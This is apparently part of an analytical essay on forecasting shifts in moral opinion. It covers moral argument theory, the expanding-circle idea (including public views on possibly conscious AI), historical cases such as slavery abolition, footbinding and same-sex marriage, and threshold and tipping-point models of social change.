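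The prediction was furthest off on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. The raters gave "yes" an advantage of 0.47, slightly more than they gave to accepting divorce. Acceptance of divorce rose by 0.36 in log odds per decade, but support for immigrants' rights fell by 0.24, enough to lower support from 50 per cent to 44 per cent. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the number of migrants grew and people began to worry about economic and social consequences, which the list of moral arguments doesn't cover. People were then answering the same question about a different situation. This is especially likely to happen with a new option, because its spread changes the situation people are judging.

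### Do the arguments cause the change?

Eriksson and colleagues consider their successful forecasts strong evidence that argument advantage directly contributes to changes in opinion. But argument advantage could predict these changes without causing them if a third factor influenced both. Of the 19 questions on which opinion moved as predicted, 13 concern sex, marriage, abortion or the roles of men and women. If religion was losing influence over family life in many countries, opinion on all of these would have moved together, in the direction that liberty arguments support.

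The global data can't rule this out. The rate of change also had a correlation of −0.65 with an opinion's advantage in loyalty, authority and purity arguments. This fits the theory, but it fits equally well with the idea that appeals to authority and purity are becoming less persuasive. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart offered another explanation, that growing prosperity turns people from material security towards self-expression and individual rights. Strimling and colleagues reply that no rival theory has predicted how fast opinion will change on each issue. They also found that argument advantage had a stronger effect in societies that rely more on harm and fairness, as their model implies, though on Inglehart's account richer and more secure societies might show the same pattern.

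The American tests did not compare the argument scores with a simpler method of forecasting. Opinions with an argument advantage are almost always more common among liberals than among conservatives, so a forecaster could ignore arguments and predict that everyone will move towards what liberals think now. To establish that the argument scores add anything, a test would have to find that they predict better than this rule.

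Experiments offer more direct evidence about causes. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people moral arguments for positions on nine issues. Harm and fairness arguments could sway people in general, while loyalty, authority and purity arguments could sway conservatives. A person's own moral concerns predicted which kind would work. Earlier similar experiments had mixed results, and even a clear effect in one sitting would not show whether such changes last and add up over decades.

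Outside the laboratory, Eriksson and colleagues found that liberals who discuss politics often hold more liberal opinions than liberals who rarely do, especially on issues where the argument advantage is large. How often conservatives discussed politics had little relation to their opinions. The model predicts both results, but the first could also arise because liberals with firmer views choose to talk about politics more.

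People also change their judgments without hearing any argument. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), participants read brief summaries of how divided or how certain other people were about an everyday dilemma, with no reasons given. They were more likely than a control group to weaken their judgments, and also more likely to strengthen them. If people often follow others in this way, an early majority could reinforce itself whichever side had the better arguments. Moral argument theory can still hold with some of this copying, provided that the bias in persuasion is strong enough to overcome it.

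### Options nobody has argued about yet

The method is especially attractive for this question because, according to Strimling and colleagues, it can forecast change on issues with no historical data once someone has measured the argument advantage. On this basis, a Swedish policy brief on the website of the Institute for Futures Studies, the Stockholm institute where Strimling works, recommends using moral arguments as indicators of shifting values even without historical data. It suggests applying such work to climate, digitalisation and migration, though migration is an odd choice given what happened to the forecast for immigrants' rights.

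An issue can lack a polling history and still be familiar, however. Vartanova and colleagues included a question only if the GSS had asked it in at least three different years, spread over at least eight, which favours issues that stayed controversial long enough for pollsters to keep asking about them. The public had been arguing about abortion, the death penalty and spanking for decades, so the arguments on each side were well known. These tests therefore give little idea how well the method would work on an option that people hear about for the first time.

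Researchers could easily collect ratings before an option exists. In 1977, a researcher could have described IVF to a hundred people and asked which arguments applied, but the answers would have depended on facts nobody had. In an invented example, 60 per cent think that preventing harm counts in favour of IVF, because childless couples suffer, and 50 per cent think that it counts against, because the baby might be damaged. Fairness scores 20 per cent for and 10 against, and liberty 50 for and 5 against. The advantage is the average of the three differences, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.45, or about 0.22. On the American equation, support would then grow from 50 per cent to about 63 per cent in ten years.

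Suppose the first babies were gravely ill, so that only 40 per cent of people saw harm as a reason in favour and 95 per cent saw it as a reason against. The advantage falls to zero and the forecast becomes "no change". Even this probably understates the effect, because the measure counts how many people think an argument applies and does not reflect how serious the harm is. A procedure that killed half the babies would score the same as one that injured a few, if the same number of people thought the argument applied.

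So the score for a new option may change, although the theory treats it as fixed. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages are stable over time. Their indirect evidence is that 25 issues showed a similar pattern of change in earlier and later periods, with a correlation of 0.66. That supports the assumption for old issues, whose arguments have had time to settle. But new facts can change the arguments about even an old practice. Smokers in restaurants could appeal to liberty with little opposition until researchers in the 1980s linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer, which gave non-smokers a strong argument from harm.

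A forecaster would also need to know how much support the option starts with, and the only measure of that is people's first reaction. The starting level eventually stops mattering, but this can take decades. With an advantage of 0.2 and the American rate of change, an option that 20 per cent of people accept would take 29 years to reach half the population and 58 years to reach 80 per cent. Over such a long period, the forecast depends mostly on the assumption that the arguments stay the same.

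## Can verdicts be forecast by assuming that moral concern keeps widening?

Forecasting from moral arguments requires a new survey for every issue, but an older idea requires none. The Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote in *History of European Morals* (1869) that moral standards differ between eras but move in a common direction. People's benevolence at first covers only the family, then widens to a class, a nation, a group of nations, all humanity and finally animals. If he was right, a forecaster can often predict a society's eventual verdict by asking which verdict extends concern further.

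Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, put Lecky's passage at the front of *The Expanding Circle* (1981) and offered an explanation for the widening it describes. He argues that people who live together have to defend their conduct to one another. "It benefits me" persuades nobody else, so they need reasons that others in the group could accept, and those reasons can't give their own interests special weight. Someone can then ask why the group's interests should count for more than a stranger's, and "they are ours" is no better an answer than "it benefits me." Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because people who step on can't tell beforehand where it will take them. He thinks it leads to equal consideration for every being that can feel pleasure or pain, and no further, because things that can't feel, such as stones, have no interests to consider.

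The beings whose interests a society counts make up its *moral circle*. If we assume that this circle keeps widening, a simple forecasting rule is to predict whichever verdict counts more beings. The rule must also predict that those who already count a little will be given more weight. As *Beyond the Expanding Circle* points out, societies rarely treated women as having no moral standing at all, so a rule only about who is inside the circle could not have predicted whether women would get the vote.

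### What the rule predicts about AI

AI that may be conscious is a current example. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) separate whether advanced AI systems will be conscious from whether society will believe they are, which gives four possible outcomes. They judge the worst to be that the systems are conscious but society denies it, because people could then cause suffering on an enormous scale. The second worst is that society believes the systems are conscious when they aren't, partly because concern for them could come at the expense of people and animals.

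Suppose companies copy, retrain and delete such systems at will, and some people object that this harms the systems. The rule predicts that the objectors will eventually win some protection for them. It doesn't predict when, or how much the systems' interests would count against people's. It also doesn't predict whether the law would, for example, ban building conscious AI or give it legal rights, since concern for the systems could motivate either. Fernandez and colleagues recommend against deliberately building conscious AI, in part because it might suffer. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies the moral circle, 69 per cent of Americans supported banning sentient AI and 38 per cent supported legal rights for it, though some of those who wanted a ban may have been worried about themselves rather than the AI.

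The rule's forecast also depends on what people come to believe about the facts. If they conclude that AI systems feel nothing, they can exclude these systems without narrowing the circle, just as Singer excludes stones. Much of the uncertainty about the verdict is over whether people will reach that conclusion, which the rule doesn't help predict.

### Has the circle widened?

Lecky and Singer relied on historical examples. Leach and colleagues (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals, and the environment*, looked for the trend in a large collection of nineteenth- and twentieth-century text, using a method that represents each word by the words that tend to appear near it. Words for moral concern became more closely associated with words for people, animals and the environment, as Lecky would have expected. But writers can express more concern for animals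 while farmers treat them worse, and farmers began keeping chickens indoors by the billion during the twentieth century.

Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, tracked 304 moral words in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. Words about harm and care became much more common after 1980, but words about loyalty to one's group became steadily more common throughout the century. Words about purity declined until around 1980 and then rebounded sharply, so anyone who had extrapolated that trend in 1980 would have been wrong about the direction of the next 25 years. (Using a word isn't the same as endorsing the value, since a book attacking nationalism also mentions loyalty.)

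Polls give mixed evidence that moral concern for animals is widening. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who think animals should have the same rights as people rose from 25 per cent in 2008 to 32 per cent in 2015, and the share who accept medical testing on animals fell from 65 per cent in 2001 to about half in the early 2020s. Yet only 4 per cent called themselves vegetarian in 2023, compared with 6 per cent in 1999. The Sentience Institute found that concern for the welfare of AI systems and opposition to building systems with minds both grew between 2021 and 2023.

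Psychologists can also measure one person's moral circle. On a scale that Charlie Crimston and colleagues published in 2016, people sort thirty entities, including relatives, foreigners, chickens, trees and murderers, into four zones of concern. The scale allows for degrees of concern, whereas Singer's circle had only an inside and an outside, as *Moral expansiveness short form* notes. *The developmental origins of moral concern* reports that adults typically put family and friends at the centre, animals and nature near the edge, and villains outside.

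The scale is too recent to reveal a historical trend, but comparisons between people suggest that concern doesn't spread in one fixed order. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, in *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, analysed surveys of more than 640,000 people and found that many place different value on nature and on human outsiders. Concern may also shrink when conditions worsen. In *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, which covers 36 countries, low trust and a sense that society was breaking down were correlated with smaller moral circles. The correlation doesn't show that distrust narrows concern, but if it does, the widening could reverse in a society that lost trust.

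Singer's explanation suggests that people will come to care about more beings as they learn to reason. But *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that in several domains younger children have wider moral circles than older ones. A child's development differs from a society's history, but the finding makes it less likely that reasoning alone widens moral concern.

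Even if the rule works, it may add little to the simpler forecast that everyone will move towards what liberals think now. Adam Waytz and colleagues found that liberals have wider moral circles than conservatives, so the two forecasts may often be the same.

### Beings that dropped out of the circle

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that people notice the beings that societies have added to the circle of moral concern and overlook those they have dropped. Ancient Greeks consulted oracles on matters of state and respected the wishes and property of gods, but developers today seldom cancel a housing project to spare a sacred place. The dead have lost standing too. Rich people could once endow perpetual prayers for their souls, but modern courts distrust perpetual bequests, and Europeans ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint. Gwern also lists prisoners and,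 if one thinks they had a claim to protection, fetuses.

One reply, from C. S. Lewis, whom Gwern quotes, is that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, which was an advance in knowledge, not morality. Similarly, people who no longer believe in gods haven't decided that a god's wishes don't matter. This reply is less convincing when applied to the dead, since everyone still believes that their great-grandparents existed and wanted things. The reply also makes the rule harder to apply, because a forecaster would first have to predict which beings people will believe in and what they will think those beings can feel.

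Some practices have risen and fallen more than once. According to Gwern, parts of northern Europe used little judicial torture under their own early governments, much more under Rome, and less after Rome fell. They used more again when centralising states revived Roman law, then finally gave up the practice. An observer during that revival could have extrapolated a trend towards more torture.

People who hold today's values also compiled the usual list of successes. They tend to describe each change that led to their own views as a widening, and each exclusion as the correction of a mistake. A medieval Christian could have compiled a similar list, from the end of human sacrifice and infanticide to the values of his own time. A defender can fairly answer that abolishing slavery gave more weight to the interests of millions of people, whoever compiles the list. Such changes may be real, but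 like the remembered cases of repugnance, they can't show how often the rule succeeds.

### Appiah's signs of future condemnation

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah proposed a more selective test in the Washington Post in 2010. *What will future generations condemn us for?* (Green, 2010) quotes his three signs that later generations will condemn a practice. First, people have already heard the arguments against it. Second, its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of giving moral reasons. Third, its supporters avoid learning uncomfortable facts about it, as people who wore slave-grown cotton avoided thinking about how it was produced. Appiah named four candidates: the American prison system, industrial meat production, the isolation of old people in institutions, and damage to the environment.

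Sixteen years later, societies haven't clearly condemned any of these practices. Appiah wrote that roughly 1 per cent of American adults were incarcerated. That share had fallen to about 0.7 per cent by 2022, but in 2024 Californians voted to toughen some sentences and rejected a ban on forced labour in prisons. Californians voted in 2018 to require more space for farm animals, but world meat production has grown by more than a fifth since 2010, and about 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming in 2022. Care homes drew heavy criticism when many residents died of covid-19, yet they are still normal in rich countries. Almost every country joined the 2015 Paris climate agreement, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024.

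A forecast of "no change" would have done about as well so far. But Appiah set no deadline, and he points out that the case against slavery had been around for centuries before abolition. Without a deadline, nobody can score his candidates as failures now, or even in 2110.

The signs might also pick out the wrong practices. In a passage quoted in GOOD's *What's the Present-Day Equivalent of Slavery?*, Appiah concedes that it can be hard to tell at the time whether a movement will become common sense, like abolition, or come to seem misguided, like prohibition. An American temperance campaigner in 1910 could have claimed that drinking showed all three signs, since everyone had heard the arguments against it, drinkers appealed to custom, and they preferred not to think about drunkards' families. Opposing camps can claim the signs too. In Crisis Magazine's *What's Headed to History's Dustbin*,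 a Catholic writer wrote that abortion fits them perfectly, though supporters of legal abortion would reply that they do offer a moral argument, based on women's liberty.

Appiah's signs are of little use for a new option, because nobody can defend it by tradition and people may not have heard the arguments. A forecaster can at most apply them to an older practice that the option would replace. Meat grown from animal cells could replace much of the meat from slaughtered animals, so a forecaster using either Appiah's signs or the widening rule would expect societies to accept it. But Italy banned its sale in 2023, and Florida and Alabama did so in 2024. Those bans may not last, but they show that when farmers' livelihoods and food traditions are at stake, a society can reject the option that spares more animals.

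### When the rule gives no forecast, or the wrong one

The widening rule fits IVF poorly. In 1978 some opponents wanted the law to protect embryos, so extending moral concern to more beings would have meant restricting the procedure. Americans came to accept it instead. The embryo's status was part of the dispute, so a forecaster in 1978 couldn't assume that the public would settle it as a defender of the rule might, by saying that an early embryo feels nothing and so was never a candidate for Singer's circle.

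In other disputes, such as the one over dwarf tossing, both sides claim to protect the same people. Supporters of a ban appeal to dwarfs' dignity and opponents appeal to their livelihood, so assuming that moral concern keeps widening doesn't help predict the verdict.

Many options raise no question about whose interests count. Of the twelve examples in the earlier table of reactions and verdicts, seven involve no clear dispute of this kind, including life insurance, pollution permits and the terrorism market. On a rough classification, the rule correctly predicts three of the other five, because indentured servitude, eugenic sterilisation and lobotomy all gave too little weight to the people who underwent them. It fails for anatomical dissection, which many people thought wronged the dead, and heart transplants, which some critics thought killed the donor, since societies accepted both. The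 examples weren't chosen at random, so three out of five is not a reliable estimate of the rule's success rate, but they suggest that the rule often doesn't apply.

### Whether the trend follows moral truth

Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that values have become more liberal because liberalism is objectively correct. By liberalism he means treating persons as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. He cites changed attitudes to war, torture, slavery, women's suffrage and empire, and says it is hard to think of any issue on which attitudes moved the other way. A local event such as the Civil War may explain why the United States freed its slaves, but he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if separate local events had led every country to abolish slavery while values also became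 more liberal on so many other issues.

Huemer argues that some people in every generation notice a few of their society's moral errors, but their culture keeps them from seeing far beyond it. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Reformers tend to be less biased than their opponents and to have more influential jobs, so society moves a step, and later reformers start from there. Huemer applies this to slavery. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is seriously unjust, so people would probably come to recognise the injustice. People also tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust. He concludes that the injustice of slavery, together with these tendencies, "renders the abolition of slavery predictable".

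If Huemer is right, verdicts are much more predictable in the long run. Accidents could delay a society's final verdict but not change it, and a forecaster could predict it by working out what was right. His account would also answer Gwern's question of why people who can foresee moral progress haven't already made it. Most people can't move far from their culture's views, so someone who reasoned better could foresee several changes before most people could accept them.

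The forecaster would still have to know the moral truth about the new option, and her own judgment comes from the culture whose errors she is trying to avoid. Huemer's liberalism is also too broad to settle many disputes. He says nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in his sense, yet ethicists disagree about embryos and AI. His principles concern persons, and people would also have to decide whether a conscious machine is a person. Even where his principles give an answer, he expects convergence to take centuries or longer, which is little help in forecasting a law twenty years ahead.

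Other writers explain the trend without moral truth. Hopster, in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the historical record fits better with the view that there are no moral truths independent of people's minds. Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress* attributes much of the change to growing wealth and argues that history shows change in values rather than convergence. While societies keep getting richer, a forecaster who credits wealth and one who credits moral learning will usually make the same predictions. But if a society grew poorer for several generations, only the forecaster who credits wealth would expect its older values to return.

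## Why do large moral changes surprise the people who live through them?

Huemer called the abolition of slavery predictable after it had already happened. Most well-informed people who lived before abolition expected slavery to last. Later generations were just as unprepared for the end of footbinding in China and the acceptance of same-sex marriage in the United States. Some of these people misjudged which way their society would go. Others misjudged only how soon it would change, and they may still have understood their society's values.

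### The British slave trade

In 1763 Adam Smith told his students in Glasgow that people's love of dominating others would probably make slavery perpetual, even though he disapproved of slavery and thought free labour was cheaper. In June 1783 British Quakers petitioned Parliament to end the slave trade. Lord North, then a senior minister, praised their humanity but replied that the trade had become necessary to almost every nation in Europe.

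Four years later a committee in London began a national campaign. Parliament received about 100 petitions against the slave trade in 1788 and 519 in 1792, the latter with some 390,000 signatures. But the campaigners expected success too soon. William Wilberforce, who led them in Parliament, wrote in January 1788 that he had little doubt of success. The Commons voted in 1792 to end the trade gradually, but the Lords stalled, and the French Revolution made reform look dangerous. Parliament didn't abolish the trade until 1807, when the Commons voted for abolition by 283 to 16. Wilberforce was right that abolition would come, but it took 19 years. Smith misjudged even the direction of change, though he was speaking of slavery in general, which Britain kept in its Caribbean colonies until the 1830s.

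Historians disagree about whether Smith could have known better. Christopher Leslie Brown points out in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many Britons disliked slavery long before 1787 and did nothing about it. In his account, the American Revolution turned their dislike into a campaign. British and American writers accused each other of hypocrisy over slavery, and after losing the war some Britons wanted to prove their nation's virtue. American independence also removed from the empire many slaveholders who would have defended the trade. Brown thinks the campaign might have been much weaker, or never have started, without the Revolution. The philosopher William MacAskill drew on this work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition was far from inevitable, and that a world with modern technology and widespread slavery was a real possibility.

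Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) showed that Britain's slave colonies were still prospering when Parliament ended the slave trade. This undermines an older theory that Britain gave up the trade because it no longer paid, removing one reason to think abolition was inevitable. But Drescher's later work, especially *Capitalism and Antislavery* (1986), gives another. Britons read newspapers, formed associations and were used to petitioning, and many thought slavery had no place on English soil. More than 10,000 people signed in the first round of petitions in Manchester, even though the city's economy relied partly on slave-grown cotton. If the society was so ready for a campaign, some other event might have started one. Other historians emphasise the revolts of enslaved people, above all in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) from 1791, which made slavery harder to maintain regardless of British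 public opinion.

Brown's best evidence is that people disliked slavery for decades without campaigning against it. This shows that moral opinion wasn't enough by itself, but not that only the American Revolution could have supplied what was missing. Smith might have learned from a survey in 1763 that many Britons would support abolition if somebody organised them, but not whether anybody would organise them.

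### The end of footbinding

For centuries many Chinese families bound their young daughters' feet so tightly that the bones broke and the feet stayed small. The Manchu emperors banned footbinding in the 1660s but soon gave up, and later criticism by Chinese writers had little effect. Then the practice collapsed within a generation. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie cites figures from Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, where the proportion of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and to practically zero in 1919.

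Few people left dated forecasts about footbinding, so the best evidence of what people expected is what they planned for. An imperial edict of 1902 asked the gentry to persuade families to stop but did not ban the practice, which suggests that the court expected slow progress. The early figures would have supported that view. A forecaster in 1899 who assumed another five-point fall every decade would have predicted 84 per cent for 1919. Extending the trend in log odds would have given 28 per cent, much closer to the actual figure. But that forecast depends on the exact difference between 99 and 94 per cent in one district, and nobody had the data at the time.

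Mackie attributes both footbinding's long persistence and its quick end to the marriage market. Parents bound their daughters' feet because respectable families wouldn't accept a bride with natural feet. A family that stopped alone would have harmed its daughter's prospects, even if every family would have preferred that all stop. From the 1870s, reformers founded societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families in an area had joined, a girl with natural feet could find a husband.

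The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah adds a motive in *The Honor Code* (2010). Educated Chinese had long known that footbinding was painful and crippling, but after a series of military defeats they also came to think it disgraced China in foreign eyes. The reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor in 1898 that nothing made the country more ridiculous. On both accounts, parents could abandon footbinding without caring more about their daughters than before, because there was a change in whom they wanted to impress and what they expected other families to do.

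Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates dispute this in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017). They surveyed elderly women in rural China and argue that footbinding kept girls sitting still to spin and weave, and that it declined where factory-made cloth destroyed the value of their work. If they are right, someone trying to predict the decline should have studied the spread of cotton mills. Footbinding declined at different rates across China, which fits this explanation well but also fits Mackie's, since marriage markets were local.

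Mackie also applied his theory to female genital cutting, where it has fit the field evidence poorly. If cutting were a marriage convention of this kind, nearly every family in a community should do it or nearly none should. Charles Efferson and colleagues reported in 2015 that rates in 45 Sudanese communities were instead spread over a wide range. So a forecaster can't assume that an old and harmful custom will collapse as soon as a few families abandon it.

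### American opinion on same-sex relations

The GSS asks Americans whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. The share answering "not wrong at all" was 11 per cent in 1973, 13 per cent in 1990, 29 per cent in 2000, 42 per cent in 2010 and 62 per cent in 2021. (The last figure comes from the survey's unusual pandemic round, and acceptance has since fallen somewhat.)

Someone who extended the trend in log odds in 1990 would have predicted about 17 per cent for 2021. Suppose another forecaster had believed in 1973 that the arguments favoured acceptance, and had expected log odds to rise by 0.65 per decade, the average rate for homosexuality in the global study by Strimling and colleagues. She would have predicted 27 per cent for 1990, twice the true figure. If she had applied the same rate again from 1990, she would have predicted 53 per cent for 2021, a much better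 forecast than the trend gave.

People close to the issue were slow to see that Americans would come to accept same-sex marriage. In 1996 Congress voted 342 to 67 in the House and 85 to 14 in the Senate to pass the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. Gallup found that year that 27 per cent of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage. In 2004 voters in thirteen states added bans to their constitutions, and Barack Obama still opposed same-sex marriage when he ran for president in 2008. Politicians' positions are only a rough guide to what they expect, but few would have opposed same-sex marriage if they had expected that position to embarrass them within a decade.

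Some people foresaw the verdict on same-sex marriage. When the Supreme Court struck down laws against gay sex in 2003, Justice Antonin Scalia warned in dissent that its reasoning would make bans on same-sex marriage hard to defend. In April 2009 the statistician Nate Silver built a simple model from past state votes, the passage of time and measures of religiosity. It implied that almost half the states would reject a marriage ban by 2012, and that Mississippi, the last, would do so in 2024. In November 2012 voters in Minnesota rejected a ban, and those in Maine, Maryland and Washington approved same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015. The direction of change was hard to see in 1990 and fairly easy to see by 2009, but Silver's model covered only voters and couldn't predict when a court would rule.

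Nobody has fully explained why opinion about homosexuality began to shift around 1990. One likely cause is that more gay people came out to their families and colleagues. Each person who came out made it a little safer for the next, and when people's choices depend on each other in this way, social change can be very hard to forecast.

### How nearly identical crowds reach opposite outcomes

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a *threshold*, the number of others who must already be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, one of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

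Suppose someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1. The person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

The same reasoning applies to any choice between two actions that depends on how many others have chosen each, such as letting a daughter's feet grow or publicly defending something the neighbours condemn. If $r_t$ is the share who have acted by step $t$, and $F(x)$ is the share of people whose threshold is $x$ or less, then

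$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

and the process stops when $F(r) = r$. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 in a crowd of 100. As he increased the spread, the final number of rioters crept up to about six. When the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100, although the average person was no keener to riot than before.

Whether a crowd riots depends partly on who happens to be in it. Suppose a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, and 100 residents gather at random. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is willing to go first, and a further 14 per cent chance that exactly one is willing to go first and nobody is willing to go second. So just over half of such crowds would have at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly.

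Within a given crowd, though, nothing is random. The outcome is hard to predict from averages, but anyone who knew all 100 thresholds could work it out. Moral values alone do not determine the outcome, because they are only part of what sets a threshold. Two people can disapprove of a custom equally strongly and have different thresholds because one of them has a job to lose. A forecaster who knew everybody's values but nothing about their fears might therefore be unable to predict the verdict.

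Small differences between people may matter less in a whole country than in a crowd. Granovetter assumed that people always act exactly when the number of others acting reaches their threshold. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who sometimes acted too early or failed to act, with an average error rate of 3 per cent. They set the spread of thresholds to the critical value Granovetter had found. Without errors, a quarter of the simulated crowds of 100 reached almost full participation and the rest failed. With errors, all of them reached it within about 25 steps, because sooner or later somebody acted early and bridged the gap between thresholds. Groups of 1,000 took about ten steps, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable.

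This suggests that one missing person would delay change in a large society rather than stop it, so its direction would be easier to forecast than its date. But the result holds only where people are fairly keen to act. Macy and Evtushenko found that where people were less keen, errors made the outcome less predictable, because a few accidental instigators sometimes set off a movement that would not otherwise have begun.

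### Views that people hide

People don't always reveal their thresholds and values in surveys, so a forecaster can't rely on surveys to learn them. The economist Timur Kuran calls it *preference falsification* when social pressure leads people to express a view other than their real one. In 1989, months before the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, Kuran published *Sparks and prairie fires*, which explains why such events surprise people. Those who come to dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so the government seems secure. Then some minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, a few more people speak up, and the government's support collapses. By 1995 he was forecasting more such surprises in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*.

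In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran recalled that Lenin told an audience only weeks before the revolution of February 1917 that he would never see the great revolution. Kuran thinks anyone could easily predict such events if people's preferences were written on their foreheads. Preference falsification hides the facts needed to predict the outcome, but it doesn't make the outcome random.

Hidden opinion explains some of the three moral changes better than others. British critics of slavery could say what they thought, but before 1787 they weren't organised. Chinese parents may have hated hurting their daughters, but nobody surveyed them. In the American case, some people seem to have hidden their opposition to change. In a 2017 study, Katherine Coffman and colleagues let some participants answer in a way that concealed their individual replies. These participants were more likely to report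 being gay or bisexual, but also more likely to object to an openly gay manager. Jeffrey Lax and colleagues used a similar method in 2016 to ask about same-sex marriage and found no sign that people were hiding opposition to it. So a forecaster can't assume that hidden views favour change.

The best evidence that people can hold a majority view without realising it comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands often made the final decision on whether their wives took a job. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) anonymously surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area. They found that 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Yet about three quarters underestimated how many others in their own session had agreed, even though the researchers paid for accurate guesses.

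The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number. All the men could choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of those who had not heard the number, 23 per cent chose the service, and hearing it raised that share by nine percentage points. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives, and 6 per cent had been to an interview, compared with 1 per cent. More of the informed men's wives also seemed to be in work, but the study was too small to establish that.

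Bursztyn and colleagues used a national survey of about 1,500 men to check whether the men were only telling researchers what they thought researchers wanted to hear. Asked directly, 82 per cent supported women's right to work. Other respondents saw a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. This method gave 80 per cent. In a separate test, a company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them face to face in shopping malls for higher pay. Only 18 per cent chose the malls, but telling women about the national survey raised this to 33 per cent.

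Men who seldom discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged others' opinions most. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, found largely the same underestimation among both men and women. But the pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family, so the result for a general statement about women working may not apply to opinions about working mothers. Bursztyn and colleagues also cite a finding that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation.

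### Tipping points in the laboratory

If people hold back because others do, there should be a *tipping point*, a level of support above which a change continues without further pressure. Researchers can rarely measure it in real societies, because they can't vary how many people support a change while holding everything else constant. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, did so with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, players met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name.

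The researchers then added activists, who had instructions to push a different name and never give in. In the five groups where activists made up 21 per cent or less, the attempt failed, and on average only 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent activists, most ordinary players switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra activist made the difference.

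Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25 per cent to be a universal figure. In their model, the tipping point rises with the number of past encounters people remember, but stays well below half. The people in the experiment also didn't care what the face was called, whereas people who think a practice is wicked may resist it even if everyone around them accepts it. In later simulations in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, a new behaviour spread quickly when more than 25 per cent were committed to it, and didn't spread within the simulated time when fewer than 19 per cent were. Between those figures, the delay depended on how many people were "explorers". Here too, timing could be much harder to forecast than direction.

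In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) tested whether a model could predict which groups would tip from one norm to another. They divided 1,020 students into 54 small societies, most with 20 members. Students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then the computer gradually switched people's payoffs until everyone would earn more from green. Anyone who failed to match their partner paid a penalty, which was largest for those who broke the norm first.

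If $b$ is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and $p$ the largest penalty, the tipping point in their model is

$$f = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{b}{p}$$

When the gain is 14 per cent of the penalty, 43 per cent of people must switch before the rest have reason to follow, but only 30 per cent must switch when the gain is 40 per cent of the penalty. According to the model, societies would change if this tipping point was below about 35 per cent and stay with blue if it was higher.

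| Condition | Tipping point | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| High tipping point | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about typical preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
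| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model was right about 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows, or 96 per cent. A forecast of "no change" would have been right about 12. That is real skill, even though the researchers estimated two of the model's parameters from the experiment itself. (It also did well when they estimated the parameters from half the conditions and predicted the rest.)

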